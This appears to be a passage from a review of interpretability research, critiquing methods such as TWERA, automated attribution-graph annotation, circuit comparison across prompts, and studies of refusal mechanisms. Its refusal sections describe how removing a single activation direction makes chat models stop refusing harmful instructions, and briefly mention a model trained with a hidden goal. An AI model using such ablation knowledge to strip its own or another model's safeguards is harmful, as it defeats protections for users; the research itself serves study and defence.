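| a word in a novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wine feature has the largest virtual weight, but it never pushes the target past its threshold. For "6 + 9", the average product of the two activations is (4 × 5) / 4 = 5. Dividing by the target's average activation of 2 gives 2.5, and multiplying by the virtual weight of 0.6 gives a TWERA of 1.5. TWERA is also 1.5 for "7 + 8". It is 1 for "in a sum", where the fraction is 10, and 0 for wine regions. This ranking looks sensible. In the 18-layer model, the same correction removed many unrelated connections from the list for the feature that promotes names of games.

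One drawback of TWERA is that it changes which connections appear to matter, as well as removing interference. For example, the "in a sum" feature's virtual weight is only a sixth of that of "6 + 9", but its TWERA is two thirds as large because it is strongly active whenever the target is. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with large TWERA values.

TWERA also depends on the data. If the sample contained one "=" after 36 + 59 and nine after sums like 27 + 48, the fraction for "6 + 9" would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 and its TWERA from 1.5 to 0.3, with no change to the model. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives this dependence as a reason not to treat TWERA as a purely weight-based method. A TWERA value describes only the text it was computed on, so a claim based on it needs a stated range, as does a claim based on traced prompts.

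Inhibition is a more serious problem for TWERA. Suppose another feature has a virtual weight of −3 to the target and an activation of 2 on a token where the other inputs add up to 4. The target's total input is then 4 − 6 = −2, so it is inactive. If this happens wherever the inhibiting feature is active, the product of the two activations is always zero. TWERA is then also zero, the same as for interference from wine regions, even though the connection reliably switches the target off.

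Turner and colleagues avoid this for some weights by calculating what the target's activation would be without the connection. In the example, the target's input and activation would both be 4 without the connection, so the connection has an effect of −4. They also call TWERA a reasonable stand-in for how strongly a weight affects the output, and suspect that a better score would help less than a better choice of features. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on their one-layer model's output barely hurt its predictions. But nearly half of the weights they sampled helped on average, which suggests that tens of millions of the 331 million virtual weights are worth keeping, so even removing interference perfectly would not leave a short list of general connections to read.

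In larger models, global weights have given clear results mainly for narrow sets of features, such as those for addition or for harmful requests. They also leave out connections through attention heads, so if a mechanism depends on where heads attend, as the antonym step seems to, its main connection will be missing.

### Split features and changing roles

No feature is active on all twelve "during" prompts. This is an example of feature splitting, in which one concept is divided among several narrower features. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for US cities might be active on every US city except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. Prompts about New York and Chicago might then share no city feature, even if the model treats both as US cities in the same way.

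Both problems make measured overlap too low. Some of the seven multilingual features that were not active on all three antonym prompts may have close counterparts on the prompts where they were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that smaller transcoders may split concepts less, but they also capture less of the model's computation.

Overlap in active features can also overstate how much mechanism two prompts share, because one feature can play different roles. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". The "4 + 5" features push towards the answer "9", as they would if the sum were the whole problem, and here that works against the right answer. But when features representing the type of expression are also active, the "4 + 5" features also feed a path that uses 9 as an intermediate value to reach 27. A count of active features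 would show this prompt and a plain "4 + 5" sharing a step. They do share the addition, but the model uses the result differently.

Two prompts' representations have at least as much in common as their feature overlap shows, but their mechanisms may share less. Grouping related features into supernodes corrects for feature splitting by counting several narrow features as one, but a broad enough group also merges features that do different things. The measured overlap therefore depends partly on how researchers draw the groups. The same applies when they count recurring features across whole sets of traced prompts.

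Checking whether a feature plays the same role across prompts requires comparing its edges on each prompt, or intervening on each. The citation experiment did this by changing "6 + 9" to "9 + 9", which changed the last digit of the year as it would in a sum. No comparable test exists for the translated paragraphs, where the features active in both languages might contribute to different predictions in each.

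## Tracing every prompt in a set

To find out how often a mechanism operates, researchers have to trace many prompts and read every graph, which is slow by hand. Several groups have automated the reading with language models or clustering programs, which makes it practical to trace a whole set of prompts and report a result for each.

### One hundred capital questions

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) traced 100 two-hop capital questions in Gemma 2 2B. All the prompts follow one template, as in "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". The intermediate step is a US state in half of them and a country outside the United States in the other half.

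For each question, the researchers pruned the graph to its 40 to 80 most influential features. A language model, GPT-5 mini, described each feature from five texts on which it is active and from the output tokens it promotes or suppresses. It used these descriptions to sort the features into named supernodes, then merged duplicates and dropped irrelevant groups in a final pass. Each graph cost about five cents. On 97 of the 100 questions, one of the supernodes corresponded to the intermediate state or country. The researchers read the other three graphs themselves and found that two contained suitable features that the pipeline had not grouped, while one contained none after pruning.

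The count covers every question, so it leaves out no failures. But Patel and colleagues wrote the questions themselves, and their printed examples include Los Angeles, Toronto, Munich and Mumbai. Gemma might handle small towns differently. The 97% therefore describes only this template and these places, and a sampling interval around it would wrongly imply that the questions were drawn at random.

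A program judged success by looking for the name of the state or country in the supernode labels. The researchers removed accidental matches by hand and restored missed ones, such as a label with "Portuguese" where the program expected "Portugal". The program also accepted labels like "say Alabama", which describe features that promote a word as the next token. Such features may support a rival answer rather than being a step towards "Montgomery", since a model asked for a capital sometimes names the state instead.

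The labelling may also have made the intermediate step too easy to find. GPT-5 mini had the question when it described each feature, and it had both the question and Gemma's three most likely answers when it grouped them. It can almost certainly identify Alabama as Birmingham's state, and for the final pass it was instructed to keep groups that name an intermediate step. If a feature were active on several southern states, GPT-5 mini could label it "Alabama" because the question calls for that state.

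Patel and colleagues tried to limit this by telling GPT-5 mini to use the question only to resolve ambiguity and to take group names from the descriptions alone. The two missed cases also show that it did not always supply the expected name. However, they report no test in which GPT-5 mini labelled the features without the question or with the wrong one. If it still answered "Alabama" when given the Birmingham features with a question about Toledo, the label could not have come from the question.

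To test whether Gemma uses the step they had found, the researchers set the features in each recovered supernode to zero, which lowered the probability of the correct answer, and then doubled them, which raised it. The directions of these effects were the same whether or not Gemma had answered the question correctly.

This is evidence that the supernodes matter, although the direct path from city to capital might be enough by itself. The paper reports no comparison with other groups of the same size. A group of Birmingham features mislabelled "Alabama" would also pass the test, since suppressing them would make "Montgomery" less likely. The wrong answers show that Gemma can have features for the right state and still fail to name its capital, so the 97% is not a success rate for two-step recall.

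Patel and colleagues also compared the pipeline's groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. It succeeded 93% of the time with the pipeline's groups, 67% with the human groups and 22% with random ones. This test favours the pipeline because it had built its groups from the same kind of descriptions. When the language model had to pick out texts instead, it succeeded 83% of the time with the pipeline's groups and 82% with the human groups.

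Both tests measure whether a group is coherent, but a coherent group can still miss the mechanism. The researchers ran the pipeline on about 200 addition prompts. In a sample of 20 of those graphs, the groups scored 87% on the first test, but only 12 of all 1,885 groups were named after an arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after digits or other surface details of the prompt. This is probably because the intermediate step in a capital question is a named place, which is easy to recognise from a feature's texts, while a lookup table feature such as "6 + 9" is harder to recognise from five texts. The result on capitals may therefore be weak evidence about behaviour classes whose steps have no everyday name.

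### A thousand graphs from Wikipedia

Patel and colleagues also used the pipeline to search for mechanisms without choosing a behaviour first. They took 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia and traced Gemma's prediction of the next word. They kept only passages for which Gemma's first choice was the true next word, with a probability of at most 80%, and excluded next words such as articles. GPT-5.4 rated each annotated graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria for interest, including hidden intermediate concepts and competing answers. The researchers used the ratings to choose ten graphs to read, and they present two of them.

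In one of the two, Gemma completes "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Several supernodes relate to rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water, and the model continues with "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that Gemma was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a typical river name, so these features may only represent the kind of name that Gemma is completing. The researchers report no intervention that would distinguish the two explanations.

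Two graphs selected for interest do not show how common such mechanisms are. The search also probably favours graphs that resemble known ones, because the instructions for GPT-5.4 listed published findings, including the hidden Texas step, as examples of what to look for. The share of all 1,000 graphs rated high for hidden concepts would give a better, though rough, estimate for this kind of text, provided someone checked a random sample of the ratings by hand.

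### Groups that hold across a set

The pipeline forms new groups for each graph, so a "Texas" group on one question has no formal connection to an "Alabama" group on another. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead forms one set of groups for a collection of questions about capitals. It traces Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and uses the model's own MLP neurons as graph nodes, not transcoder features.

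On each question, every neuron has two lists of numbers. One records how much of its activation came from each token of the prompt, and the other how much it contributed to each of the five most likely answers. If the similarity between two neurons is a on the first list and c on the second, with negative values set to zero, their combined similarity is

2ac / (a + c)

For a = 0.9 and c = 0.1 this gives 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5. Two neurons that respond to the same words but push towards different answers therefore get a low value, which keeps them in separate groups. Arora and colleagues averaged this value over the questions on which both neurons appear in the graph, then divided the neurons into 64 groups, a number they chose by hand.

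Neurons that never appear in the same graph get a similarity of zero, so the method can't directly detect if a Texas neuron and a California neuron play the same role on different questions. The groups it found include "Dallas Texas", "Los Angeles California" and "Georgia Savannah". Each group appears to combine a city with its state, which merges the intermediate step with its input. Such groups can't establish that Llama has one general step for recalling a state.

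For the second step, the method did find a common group, which they labelled "capital city first token". Arora and colleagues set each group to zero on three of the questions:

| Correct answer | Its probability without the city-and-state group | Most likely answer without the "capital city first token" group |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 52.7% | Texas (93.4%) |
| Sacramento | 89.1% | California (87.1%) |
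| Atlanta | 5.5% | Georgia (96.5%) |

Without the capital group, Llama named the state on all three questions, which suggests that the same neurons are responsible for the second step each time. Removing the city-and-state groups had much less consistent effects. Removing "Dallas Texas" had a large effect on "Austin", which normally had a probability of 96.5%. Removing "Los Angeles California" hardly affected "Sacramento", which had a probability of about 93% under most other ablations. On the third question, Llama gave "Atlanta" a probability of only about a third under most ablations and usually preferred "Georgia".

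Someone who had steered only the Dallas question would have expected a much larger drop for "Sacramento". The results do not explain the difference. Llama may have a stronger direct link from Los Angeles to Sacramento, or other groups may carry the information about California. Three questions are too few to show which pattern is more common.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues used variation within a set of prompts to look for causes of harmful answers. They traced more than 150 variants of a prompt on which Llama sometimes gives dangerous advice about leftover pills. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5% across the variants. They divided the neurons into 20 groups and calculated how strongly each group's influence correlated with that rate. They then set groups to zero or doubled them on the original prompt, which had a harmful answer rate of 28% according to their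 own judge.

Two groups behaved as their correlations predicted. A group that responds to "pills" had a correlation of −0.70, and setting the group to zero raised the rate to 88%. A group that responds to "ridiculous" had a correlation of 0.71, and doubling the group raised the rate to 90%. The other three groups in their table went against the prediction. For example, two had correlations of −0.41 and −0.57, which suggests that they protect against harmful advice, but setting either group to zero reduced the rate to 0%. Arora and colleagues think one of them is necessary for following instructions in general. Even a correlation over a whole set of prompts therefore needs to be confirmed by an intervention.

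### Probe prompting before and after controls

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) introduced probe prompting, which labels a feature by its behaviour on new prompts, whereas Patel and colleagues label a feature from texts on which it is active. A language model proposes concepts related to a traced prompt and writes five to ten probes, which keep the prompt's sentence structure but vary its content. The program records where each feature is most active on each probe. Fixed rules then sort the features into those that represent a concept, those that link concepts and those that promote a particular output.

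The first version covered only five prompts. In one comparison, Birardi checked which of 39 features from the Dallas graph behaved the same way on the Oakland prompt. Twenty-five did (64%), and their average layer was 6.3, compared with 16.4 for the other 14. Birardi concluded that early layers carry general structure and late layers specialise in particular answers.

Shared wording is a simpler explanation for much of this. The groups that transferred include those for "is", "capital" and "containing", which appear in both prompts, while the groups for "Dallas" and "Texas" did not. Features that respond to particular words will be active on any prompt with those words, whatever mechanism produces the answer. The first version also had no interventions. Birardi called its validation correlational and proposed a larger test on all US state capitals.

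That test is in the June 2026 version, retitled *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, which also contains the 49-state Dallas swaps. It adds three other kinds of two-hop question, about books' authors, companies' founders and painters' first names. For each pair of questions, the experiment suppressed features from one and amplified features from the other. A swap succeeded if the second question's answer appeared in the model's continuation.

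Each question has three groups of features, for the input (such as the city), the intermediate step (the state) and the answer (the capital). The experiments tried every combination of these groups, and searched for a better strength when a swap failed:

| Domain | Swaps | All three groups, default strength | Best single combination for the domain | Best combination and strength for each swap | Random features, best result for each swap |
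|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0% |
| Companies | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random controls are the main improvement over the first version. Each swap had three random draws with the same search over strengths, so the controls could also have benefited from luck. The labelled features had more tries, with seven combinations, but that can't account for the gap between 0.7% for the controls and 72.8% for the labelled features. The labelled groups clearly contain information about the target answer.

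The 72.8% success rate overstates how reliably they redirect the model, because it takes the best result for each swap after the fact. A researcher who used all three groups at the default strength would have succeeded on less than a third of the swaps. The criterion for success is also generous. One painting swap counted as a success although the probability of the new name, "Claude", never rose much above 6%.

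The results also differ by domain. In the book questions, changing only the book's features redirected 63.3% of swaps, compared with 10.0% for the author's features and 8.9% for the character's. This is good evidence that the intermediate step matters for these questions. In the painting questions, no combination worked on more than 6.7% of swaps. Someone who had tested only books would have overestimated how well the method works on two-hop recall in general.

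Birardi found the same problem with a measure of success. For swaps that lowered the scores of both answers, an earlier analysis checked whether the new answer's score ever rose above its normal level. On US capitals, it did so for 92% of swaps with labelled features and 29% with random ones, so the measure seemed to distinguish the two, but on books the figures were 92% and 89%. The book questions have only a few possible answers, so almost any strong disturbance can raise the right one's score.

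### One task, several circuits

All these studies look for an expected step on each prompt. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead asked whether prompts for a single task share a circuit. They studied indirect object identification, in which a model has to name the person who received an object. GPT-2's circuit for this task is well studied. Researchers usually trace such a task by averaging over many prompts, which assumes that the prompts share one circuit.

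Franco and colleagues wrote 15 templates that differ only in surface wording, such as the introductory clause, and used each with two name orders. In "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the recipient's name comes first. The other order begins "When Tom and Anna went to the shop". With 100 prompts for each combination of template and name order, the set has 3,000 prompts. They ran all of them on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and, for each model, traced every prompt it answered correctly.

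Their method explains where attention heads attend, which attribution graphs usually freeze, and it uses no replacement model or transcoders. It splits each head's QK circuit into channels, which are pairs of directions with one on the query side and one on the key side. Earlier components influence the head by writing into these channels, and each contribution is called a signal. The method estimates how much each signal adds to an attention weight, then removes the largest signals until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the method repeats the process on the components that sent them.

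The nodes in these circuits are whole attention heads and MLP layers, plus input tokens. The circuits therefore show why heads attend where they do, but not what happens inside an MLP layer, which attribution graphs describe best. Variation in these circuits does not prove that attribution graphs vary in the same way.

To compare two circuits, Franco and colleagues treated each as a set of parts and calculated the Jaccard distance between them:

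d(A, B) = 1 − (number of parts in both) / (number of parts in at least one)

The distance is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits with nothing in common. They defined the parts in three ways: as nodes, as edges, and as edges with the channel each one uses. In an invented example, two circuits contain the same four nodes, P, Q, R and S. The first has the edges P→Q, P→R, Q→S and R→S, and the second has Q→R instead of P→R. Only P→Q uses the same channel in both.

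| Parts compared | In both | In at least one | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Edges | 3 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Edges with channels | 1 | 7 | 0.86 |

This is one circuit by the first measure but nearly two unrelated circuits by the third. Franco and colleagues then grouped the prompts with a clustering method that repeatedly merges the two closest groups. They used edges with channels because these gave clearer clusters than nodes or edges alone.

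Choosing the definition with the clearest clusters could have biased the analysis towards finding several circuits, but the clusters also matched properties of the prompts that the clustering method had not used. In GPT-2 Small, they split mainly by name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they followed the wording of the template, and name order had little consistent effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits separated only weakly by name order, and circuits from the same template were, on average, almost as far apart as circuits from the whole set. Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models has a single circuit for the task.

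This is the strongest evidence against assuming one circuit per task, and it makes prompt variants harder to choose. In GPT-2 Small, a researcher who traced one prompt and then varied only the wording could easily miss the second family. In Pythia, a researcher who varied only the name order could miss most of the variation. Researchers can't tell which change matters from one traced prompt, and they can't reliably infer it from results on another model.

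The set cannot show how common each family is in ordinary text, because the researchers gave both name orders equal weight. Tracing only the prompts the model answers correctly can also distort the proportions. Suppose the model uses one circuit on half the prompts and gets 90% of them right, and uses another on the other half and gets 50% right. The first circuit would then account for 45 of every 70 traced prompts, or 64%. Neither problem weakens the conclusion that there is more than one circuit.

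### Representative circuits

Franco and colleagues found families of prompts with similar circuits, so tracing one prompt can reveal something about others in its family. They propose describing each family by a representative circuit, the one with the lowest average distance to the others. For example, if circuits A and B are 0.3 apart, A and C 0.4, and B and C 0.6, the average distances are 0.35 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.5 for C, so A is the representative.

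A representative is a circuit the model used on a real prompt, so it avoids Caramazza's objection to averages. But every family has a representative, even if its circuits differ widely. The average distance shows how well the representative summarizes the others, and a family of Gemma circuits may be too varied for any one circuit to summarize well.

Franco and colleagues then compared representatives by what their heads respond to rather than by which parts they contain. For each head, they combined the incoming signals into one direction on the query side and one on the key side, and measured how well these directions matched between representatives. Some signal routes recurred across families, and in other cases different heads played similar roles. The Jaccard distance counts such substitutes as complete mismatches, so it can overstate how much two circuits differ in the steps they carry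 out.

### When two circuits count as the same

The level of comparison may also explain why two findings about GPT-2 Small appear to conflict. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* found the same components at work on altered prompts, whereas Franco and colleagues found separate families. Both can be true if most prompts use the same heads but the heads communicate through different channels. The methods also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

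An August 2026 study of concept probes supports a view between one shared circuit and many separate ones. Its graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core, and the top features were 6 to 21 times more frequent across graphs than random ones. These ratios show that the overlap is not due to chance, but they don't measure how many graphs share the core. If a random feature appeared in 1% of the graphs, a feature 21 times more frequent would still be missing from 79% of them.

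The Jaccard distance can hide a core of this kind because it gives minor and decisive parts equal weight. Suppose two graphs have 50 features each and share 10. The distance is 1 − 10/90, or 0.89, which suggests that they have little in common. But if those 10 features carry 70% of the influence in each graph, in the same proportions, a weighted version gives a much smaller distance. It compares each feature's influence in the two graphs, then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. The result is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 0.54, so the weighted distance is 0.46.

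The choice of unit also affects the results. When Patel and colleagues repeated their 100 capital questions with MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, the pipeline placed only 22% of the neurons in supernodes, compared with 60% of the features. On the question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. A researcher who used only neurons might have concluded that Gemma skips the intermediate step on that question.

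Grouping features involves a similar choice. Birardi's rules sort them into four roles, counting two kinds of concept feature separately, while three statistical methods for estimating the number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13. The four roles deliberately simplify that structure. The Dallas and Oakland graphs have the same form when described by broad roles, a city followed by a state and a capital, but more than a third of the individual Dallas features fail to transfer.

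How specific a claim should be depends on its purpose. "Gemma recalls the state before it names the capital" is a claim about the roles features play, so it can be true even if different features fill those roles on every prompt. A researcher who wants to intervene needs a more specific claim, because suppressing the Texas features that matter on the Dallas prompt may not affect the answer to a question about Birmingham.

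## Refusal, from single requests to a general mechanism

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines some questions because it lacks the answer and others because the request is harmful. Both kinds of reply tend to begin with "I apologize", so the output alone doesn't reveal whether they share a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues traced examples of each and found that they involved different features. For missing knowledge, they used a short chain of prompts, each testing an idea suggested by the previous one. For harmful requests, they traced one refusal in detail and then looked for features that recur across 200 others.

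### Declining by default

The first prompt asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. Outside the chat format, the model completed a sentence about him by guessing pickleball. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. In the graph for the first word of that apology, features related to sport push towards naming a sport, but a path through "can't answer" features outweighs them. Those features are active on text where an assistant questions a premise or says it has too little information.

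Two groups of features feed into "can't answer". The first is active on chat-formatted prompts in general, which suggests that the model declines unless something prevents it. The second receives input from the name's tokens and a generic feature for first names. Lindsey and colleagues labelled this group "unknown name" because of its place in the circuit, although its features are active on surnames of all kinds.

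If the model declines by default, something must inhibit its "can't answer" features when it does have an answer. The researchers tested this by tracing the same question about Michael Jordan, for which those features are inactive or weaker. In the graph, features for Jordan and a group of features for known answers and entities inhibit the "can't answer" features. The prediction could have failed, so this second prompt is better evidence than another unknown name would have been.

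They then changed one group at a time, at strengths measured relative to the group's highest normal activation:

| Question about | Group changed | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | "can't answer" | −10× | "Chess" (39%) |
| Batkin | "known answer" | +5× | "Chess" (51%) |
| Batkin | "unknown name" | −20× | "Chess" (88%) |
| Jordan | "can't answer" | +20× | start of a refusal (54%) |
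| Jordan | "known answer" | −20× | sometimes words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | "unknown name" | +20× | "Basketball" (99%) |

The last experiment contradicted the simple account. On the Batkin prompt, suppressing "unknown name" had reduced "can't answer" to 7% of its normal activity. On the Jordan prompt, activating "unknown name" left "can't answer" at 8%, about the same as before, and stronger steering broke the model's output before it produced a refusal. Perhaps the features for Jordan inhibit "can't answer" too strongly for any other input to matter. The label may also be wrong, or the connection may depend on attention patterns that differ between the two prompts.

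These results also call for caution because the experiments needed 5 to 20 times the normal activation, whereas the swaps between US states needed only twice. As with the Texas features, a strongly negative setting does more than turn a feature off, so the 88% for "Chess" does not show that the model needs the "unknown name" features to decline. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have identified only part of the mechanism.

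### A familiar name without an answer

Jordan's name is familiar to the model, and the model can also name his sport, so the sports prompts can't show whether the "known answer" features track knowledge of the answer or only familiarity with the name. Two questions about researchers help distinguish these possibilities.

When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model said it could not do so confidently. The graph again contained "can't answer" features, which received input from the chat format and from two features for unknown names. None of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When the researchers activated them at 5×, the model described Batson as a researcher but still declined to give a title. At 15×, it invented a supposedly famous work called "The Batson Principle".

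When asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them raised the activity of "unknown name" and "can't answer", and with enough inhibition the model declined to answer. The familiar name seems to have switched off the default refusal even though the model lacked the answer.

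An account that began with an invented athlete helped to explain this real error. The account also fits earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities and caused refusals and hallucinations by steering those features. The four prompts support the claim that some hallucinations arise this way, but they don't show how many do.

They also leave out one informative combination, where the name is unfamiliar but the model could give the answer. If familiarity alone controls the default, the model should decline such a question even though it could complete the same fact in plain text.

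Four prompts are too few to support the claim that "can't answer" is active by default on any chat prompt. In the same paper, Lindsey and colleagues tested a similar claim properly for the model with a hidden goal, using 100 short questions and statements with and without the chat format. A feature for reward-model biases was active on all 100 with the format and on only one of them without it. A comparable test of "can't answer" would need many questions that the model can answer and many that it can't, because on this account known answers suppress the features.

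### One refused advertisement

The work on harmful requests began with a prompt asking for an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. The model refuses, but it will write an advertisement for either product alone, so neither product's name is enough by itself to cause the refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "I" at the start of the refusal. Because the model's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", this word is a reasonable stand-in for the decision to refuse, but it would miss refusals that open differently. In the graph, features for the two products activate features for the danger of mixing them. The danger features feed a "harmful request" group, then a group for refusing, then a group that promotes "I". The researchers describe the boundaries between these three groups as fuzzy. Features for the assistant's role and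 for refusal also suppress a group for warning the user.

Removing different groups changed the reply in different ways:

| Group removed | The model's reply |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the products | the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Chat format | an immediate warning |

The model's warning came late in the first case because the danger features could become active on the product names in its own reply, where the researchers had not suppressed anything. The second case is the most informative for a general claim because it suggests that using knowledge of the danger and refusing are separate steps. Without the "harmful request" features, the model still used that knowledge but no longer refused outright.

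These interventions used two to three times the normal activation, much less than in the experiments on unknown names. However, the researchers recorded only the model's most likely reply in each condition, so the results don't show how often it would refuse. They also don't show whether the same "harmful request" features matter for fraud or threats, though the features are active on many kinds of harmful request, which is a reason to expect it.

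### Averaging over two hundred requests

To look beyond the advertisement, Lindsey and colleagues followed global weights that account for co-activity. They found features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, upstream of a general "harmful request" feature, and refusal features downstream in later layers. The features for particular harms are mostly active on ordinary text and not in chats. The researchers suggest that the model learns many separate categories of harm in pretraining, and that later training as an assistant connects these categories to general "harmful request" features.

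In support, they report that transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. This is weak evidence by itself, because a transcoder trained on almost no refusals is unlikely to learn features for them, whether or not the model has them.

The researchers then traced 200 varied harmful prompts from *SORRY-Bench*, a test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, with 440 basic instructions spread evenly over 44 topics. They averaged each feature's influence over the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential where the model refused, and these features had strong connections to each other in the global weights. They fell into several weak clusters by meaning, which suggests the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

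The average is good evidence that the "harmful request" features are not peculiar to cleaning products. But it can hide a great deal, as an invented example shows:

| Feature | Influence where it matters | Prompts where it matters | Average over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 200 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.04 | 100 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | 10 | 0.01 |

A and B have the same average influence, although B plays no part in half of the refusals. C has the lowest average, but on its ten prompts it has ten times as much influence as A. A researcher who kept only features with an average of at least 0.015 would drop C and miss a rare route to refusal.

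The ranking also favours general features because it averages influence over all 200 prompts. If the prompts were spread evenly over the 44 topics, each topic would have four or five. A feature that matters on only five prompts would need 40 times as much influence on those prompts to reach the same average as a feature that matters on all 200. General features therefore top the list partly because of the averaging, and their presence there doesn't show that refusals depend little on topic-specific features.

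Averaging node influence also discards the edges, and two features could both rank high without ever mattering on the same prompt. The global weights fill in only some of the connections. If the researchers measured influence with absolute values, as they do for pruning, a feature that suppresses refusal could rank as high as one that promotes it. Interventions on the recurring features across the 200 prompts would have shown which ones the refusals depend on, but the researchers report none.

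### Requests the model answers

Lindsey and colleagues also found that an indirectly worded harmful request did not at first activate the harm features, and they could not fully explain why from their graphs. No one could have predicted this result from any set of graphs of refused requests.

Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a researcher who traces all 900 refusals finds the "harmful request" features active every time. These graphs do not show whether the features detect harm reliably, because they leave out the 100 requests the model did not refuse. If the features were inactive on those 100, they miss one harmful request in ten. If they were active but outweighed by other features, they detected all 1,000 and the fault lies later in the model. The two faults need different repairs, but the 900 graphs would be the same in either case.

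An inactive harm feature would be missing from the graphs of the 100 answered requests, so the researcher would also need to trace a similar request that the model refuses, as with Jordan and Batkin.

Some researchers have therefore turned to prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* uses three such handwritten prompts, including one about how to test a new bacterium in a laboratory. The open model Gemma 2 2B answered all three. For each prompt, the study found features that can push the model into refusing, such as one for infectious disease. These results show what could make a model refuse a harmless question, but they don't explain why a model answers a harmful one. Three prompts are also too few to show how often the same features matter.

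*CRaFT* (2026) selects refusal features by combining attribution graphs with boundary prompts, instead of relying only on a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. It therefore traces the model where the decision between refusing and complying is closest. However, its graphs describe a model that runs on the transcoder's estimates, and they have no error nodes. Errors in the estimates therefore become part of the explanation, which could matter more near the boundary, where a small error might change whether the model refuses.

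### Refusal directions

Another line of research starts from many prompts at once. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computed a vector r, the difference between a model's average activity on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. If r̂ is the same vector scaled to length one, researchers can remove the direction from the residual stream x, or add it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

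x′ = x + αr

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer when one direction was removed from their activations at every layer and token. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. The paper therefore called it necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Because r comes from a whole set of prompts, it can't be an accident of one of them, as a circuit-tracing result can. But unlike circuit tracing, this method shows none of the steps between reading a request and refusing it, and a route that only a few prompts use barely affects the average. Lindsey and colleagues think that such directions may represent harm in general, not the act of refusing, although they acknowledge that Claude 3.5 Haiku may differ from the models in earlier studies because of stronger safety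 training.

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. According to *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), these directions fill a cone, so if r₁ and r₂ are its basis directions, every combination a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ with non-negative weights also controls refusal. Adding dimensions made the cone less effective, and its effectiveness fell faster in the smaller Qwen2.5 models. The paper leaves open whether basis directions at right angles belong to independent mechanisms, since later layers can combine them. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) argues against the focus on right angles. It searches for several closely related directions and suggests that refusal occupies a manifold, a curved region of the model's activity.

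In a larger comparison, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, professional advice, ambiguous questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. They used three open models and 32 prompts of each kind per direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals of unclear or impossible requests.

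A similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 is high compared with that of two random directions, which would be almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Part of the similarity may come from the method, because most of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average of the same harmless prompts.

When Joad and colleagues added the directions instead of comparing them, the differences almost disappeared. Each direction made the model refuse more harmful requests and, in parallel, more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details. The similar refusal rates are partly a result of the design, since the researchers chose strengths that reached at least 90% refusal on harmful prompts. The parallel rise in refusals of harmless prompts is more informative, but many different interventions could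 force a refusal without sharing a mechanism in normal use.

Removing a direction separated the categories better. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear, exceeded its abilities or treated it as a person. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly.

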